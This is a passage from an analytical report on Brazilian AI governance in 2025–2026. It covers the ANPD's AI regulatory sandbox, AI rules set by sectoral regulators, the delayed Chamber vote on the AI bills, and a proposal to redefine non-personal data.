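The ANPD's most concrete experience so far is a regulatory sandbox for AI. TozziniFreire reports that the ANPD selected three companies, began the first cycle on 18 March 2026 and planned to run the sandbox until December. The companies' products are a security platform for autonomous AI agents, a system for managing railways in real time, and a medical assistant. In its first report, dated 2 July, the ANPD found that the companies and the University of São Paulo's AI centre needed to communicate better.

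The railway project bears on Kaufman's premise because the company pseudonymises its data, replacing names and other identifiers with codes, even though managing trains sounds like a use without personal data. The company would have no reason to do this if the data had nothing to do with people. Still, this is one project out of three, and a data protection agency chose all of them.

Other regulators acted on AI without waiting for the ANPD. In April 2025 Anatel adopted eight binding principles for AI in telecommunications, including non-discrimination and explainability. The Federal Council of Medicine went further in February 2026, with rules that leave the final decision to the doctor and forbid AI systems from giving a diagnosis directly to a patient. In July 2026 the securities commission created a division whose tasks include guidelines on advanced analytical tools.

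These measures support Kaufman's view that specialised bodies can act on their own, and the medical rules are more specific than those a general authority would probably write. They also show why both Palma and the Senate wanted a body to cover the remaining cases, since none of the measures would help a job applicant rejected by a shop's recruitment software.

Machado da Costa (2026), in *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs*, reported in September that technology companies also feared the ANPD was losing influence to the Ministry of Justice over rules for digital platforms. Platform rules are separate from AI supervision, but if ministries already compete with the ANPD over them, a council of ministers above the agency could make that competition worse.

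### Two bills without a vote

After Ribeiro missed the 2025 deadline, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, agreed a new timetable with him, with a report due on 19 May 2026 and a vote by the full Chamber on 27 May. They missed both dates. On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing the report (O Dia, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*, 2026). Motta also wanted to reach an understanding with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The Senate's agreement matters because any changes the Chamber makes to PL 2338 go back to the Senate for a final decision.

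In July the Chamber postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 21 August the committee was still waiting for Ribeiro's report and had no date for a vote. TozziniFreire blamed the delay on political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar.

Both bills are probably still before the Chamber, as there is no known report of a vote on either between the elections and early December 2026. Until Congress acts, the ANPD can supervise AI only through its existing powers, chiefly over personal data. The deputies have to reconcile two versions of the SIA, one with the ANPD as coordinator and the other with the CBIA above the ANPD.

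### Maranhão on non-personal data

There is no known statement by Maranhão from 2025 or 2026 on the AI authority, the executive's bill or certification. He did return to Congress in this period, for a Chamber hearing on PL 5.960/2025, a bill on the data economy. In his slides, *Fomento a economia de dados e a definição de dados não pessoais*, he proposed a new definition of non-personal data. The slides are undated, but he cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice of 4 September 2025, so the hearing took place after that.

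The bill defined non-personal data essentially as whatever is not personal data. Maranhão wanted data extracted from personal records to count as non-personal if the purpose of the processing did not directly concern an individual and re-identifying someone would take disproportionate time, cost and work. One of his examples is training AI models that generalise patterns. He relied on the EU ruling to argue that coded data are not necessarily personal for everyone who holds them.

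The proposal could indirectly reduce what the ANPD supervises under data protection law. If a supplier trained tumour-detection software on a hospital's scans, for example, the data produced by the training might no longer count as personal under that law. Fewer AI uses would then involve personal data, which would strengthen Kaufman's premise. But Maranhão did not draw that conclusion, and the two AI bills would give the ANPD powers that do not depend on whether a system uses personal data.
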